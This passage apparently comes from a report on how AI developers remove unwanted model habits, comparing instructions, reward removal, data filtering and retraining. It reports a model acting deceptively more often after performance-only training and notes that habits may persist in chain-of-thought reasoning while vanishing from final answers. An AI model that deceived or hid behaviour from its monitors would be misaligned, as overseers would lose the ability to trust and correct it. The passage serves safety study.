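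A reversible change is cheap only if someone notices the damage early. If mistakes cost $50,000 a week and nobody connects them with the new setting for 20 weeks, the change costs $1 million, as much as the retraining. A loss like the one Maniparambil and colleagues looked for could easily go unnoticed that long, because it hardly showed in single attempts. Switching the setting back also can't recover a customer's deleted files. The company should therefore decide what it will measure before a trial begins, and include some unusually difficult tasks in the trial.

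When a habit is dangerous enough, h is so large that almost any delay does too much harm. Taking the model out of use is then the right first step, and the company can still study it later if it keeps the weights.

### What each kind of change leaves in place

Developers have four common ways of acting on a habit, and each leaves something behind:

| Change | What it leaves in place | How to undo it |
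|---|---|---|
| Telling the model not to do it | The tendency in the weights | Delete the instruction |
| Removing the reward that favoured it | What the model has already learned, and examples in the training data | Restore the reward and train further |
| Filtering it out of the data | Any reward that could bring it back | Train again on the full data |
| Retraining the model against it | The original cause, and other ways of getting the same result | Return to the stored weights |

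An instruction is the easiest change to reverse, so it suits a first trial, but its effect can be superficial. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) discusses research in which models told to use a particular language used it far more reliably in their final answers than in the reasoning before them. A habit may therefore disappear from the final answers but continue in the chain of thought, so a removal test that uses an instruction has to check both.

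Removing a reward stops it from reinforcing the habit further but doesn't weaken what the model has already learned. The habit may persist if it doesn't affect the remaining rewards, and it may continue to spread if it is a by-product of something that still earns a reward.

Filtering should work best on inherited behaviour. In Kou and colleagues' study, zero-RL rarely introduced "wait" by itself, so keeping the word out of the data might keep it out of the model. But many of the reasoning traces that contain "wait" also contain corrected mistakes, and a developer who deleted them all might lose useful examples of checking. Replacing the word and keeping the rest of the document would be safer.

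Retraining changes the weights directly, so it can remove a tendency that an instruction would only suppress. But its effects are the hardest to predict, as the results for o3 show, and they may not last. The Decoder describes an experiment in which a model received safety training and then further training only for performance. After the further training, it acted deceptively more often again and referred to its safety rules less often. If a habit returns once ordinary training resumes, something in that training probably favours it. The developer then has a better idea where to look for the reinforced effect, and a reason to change the reward before retraining again.
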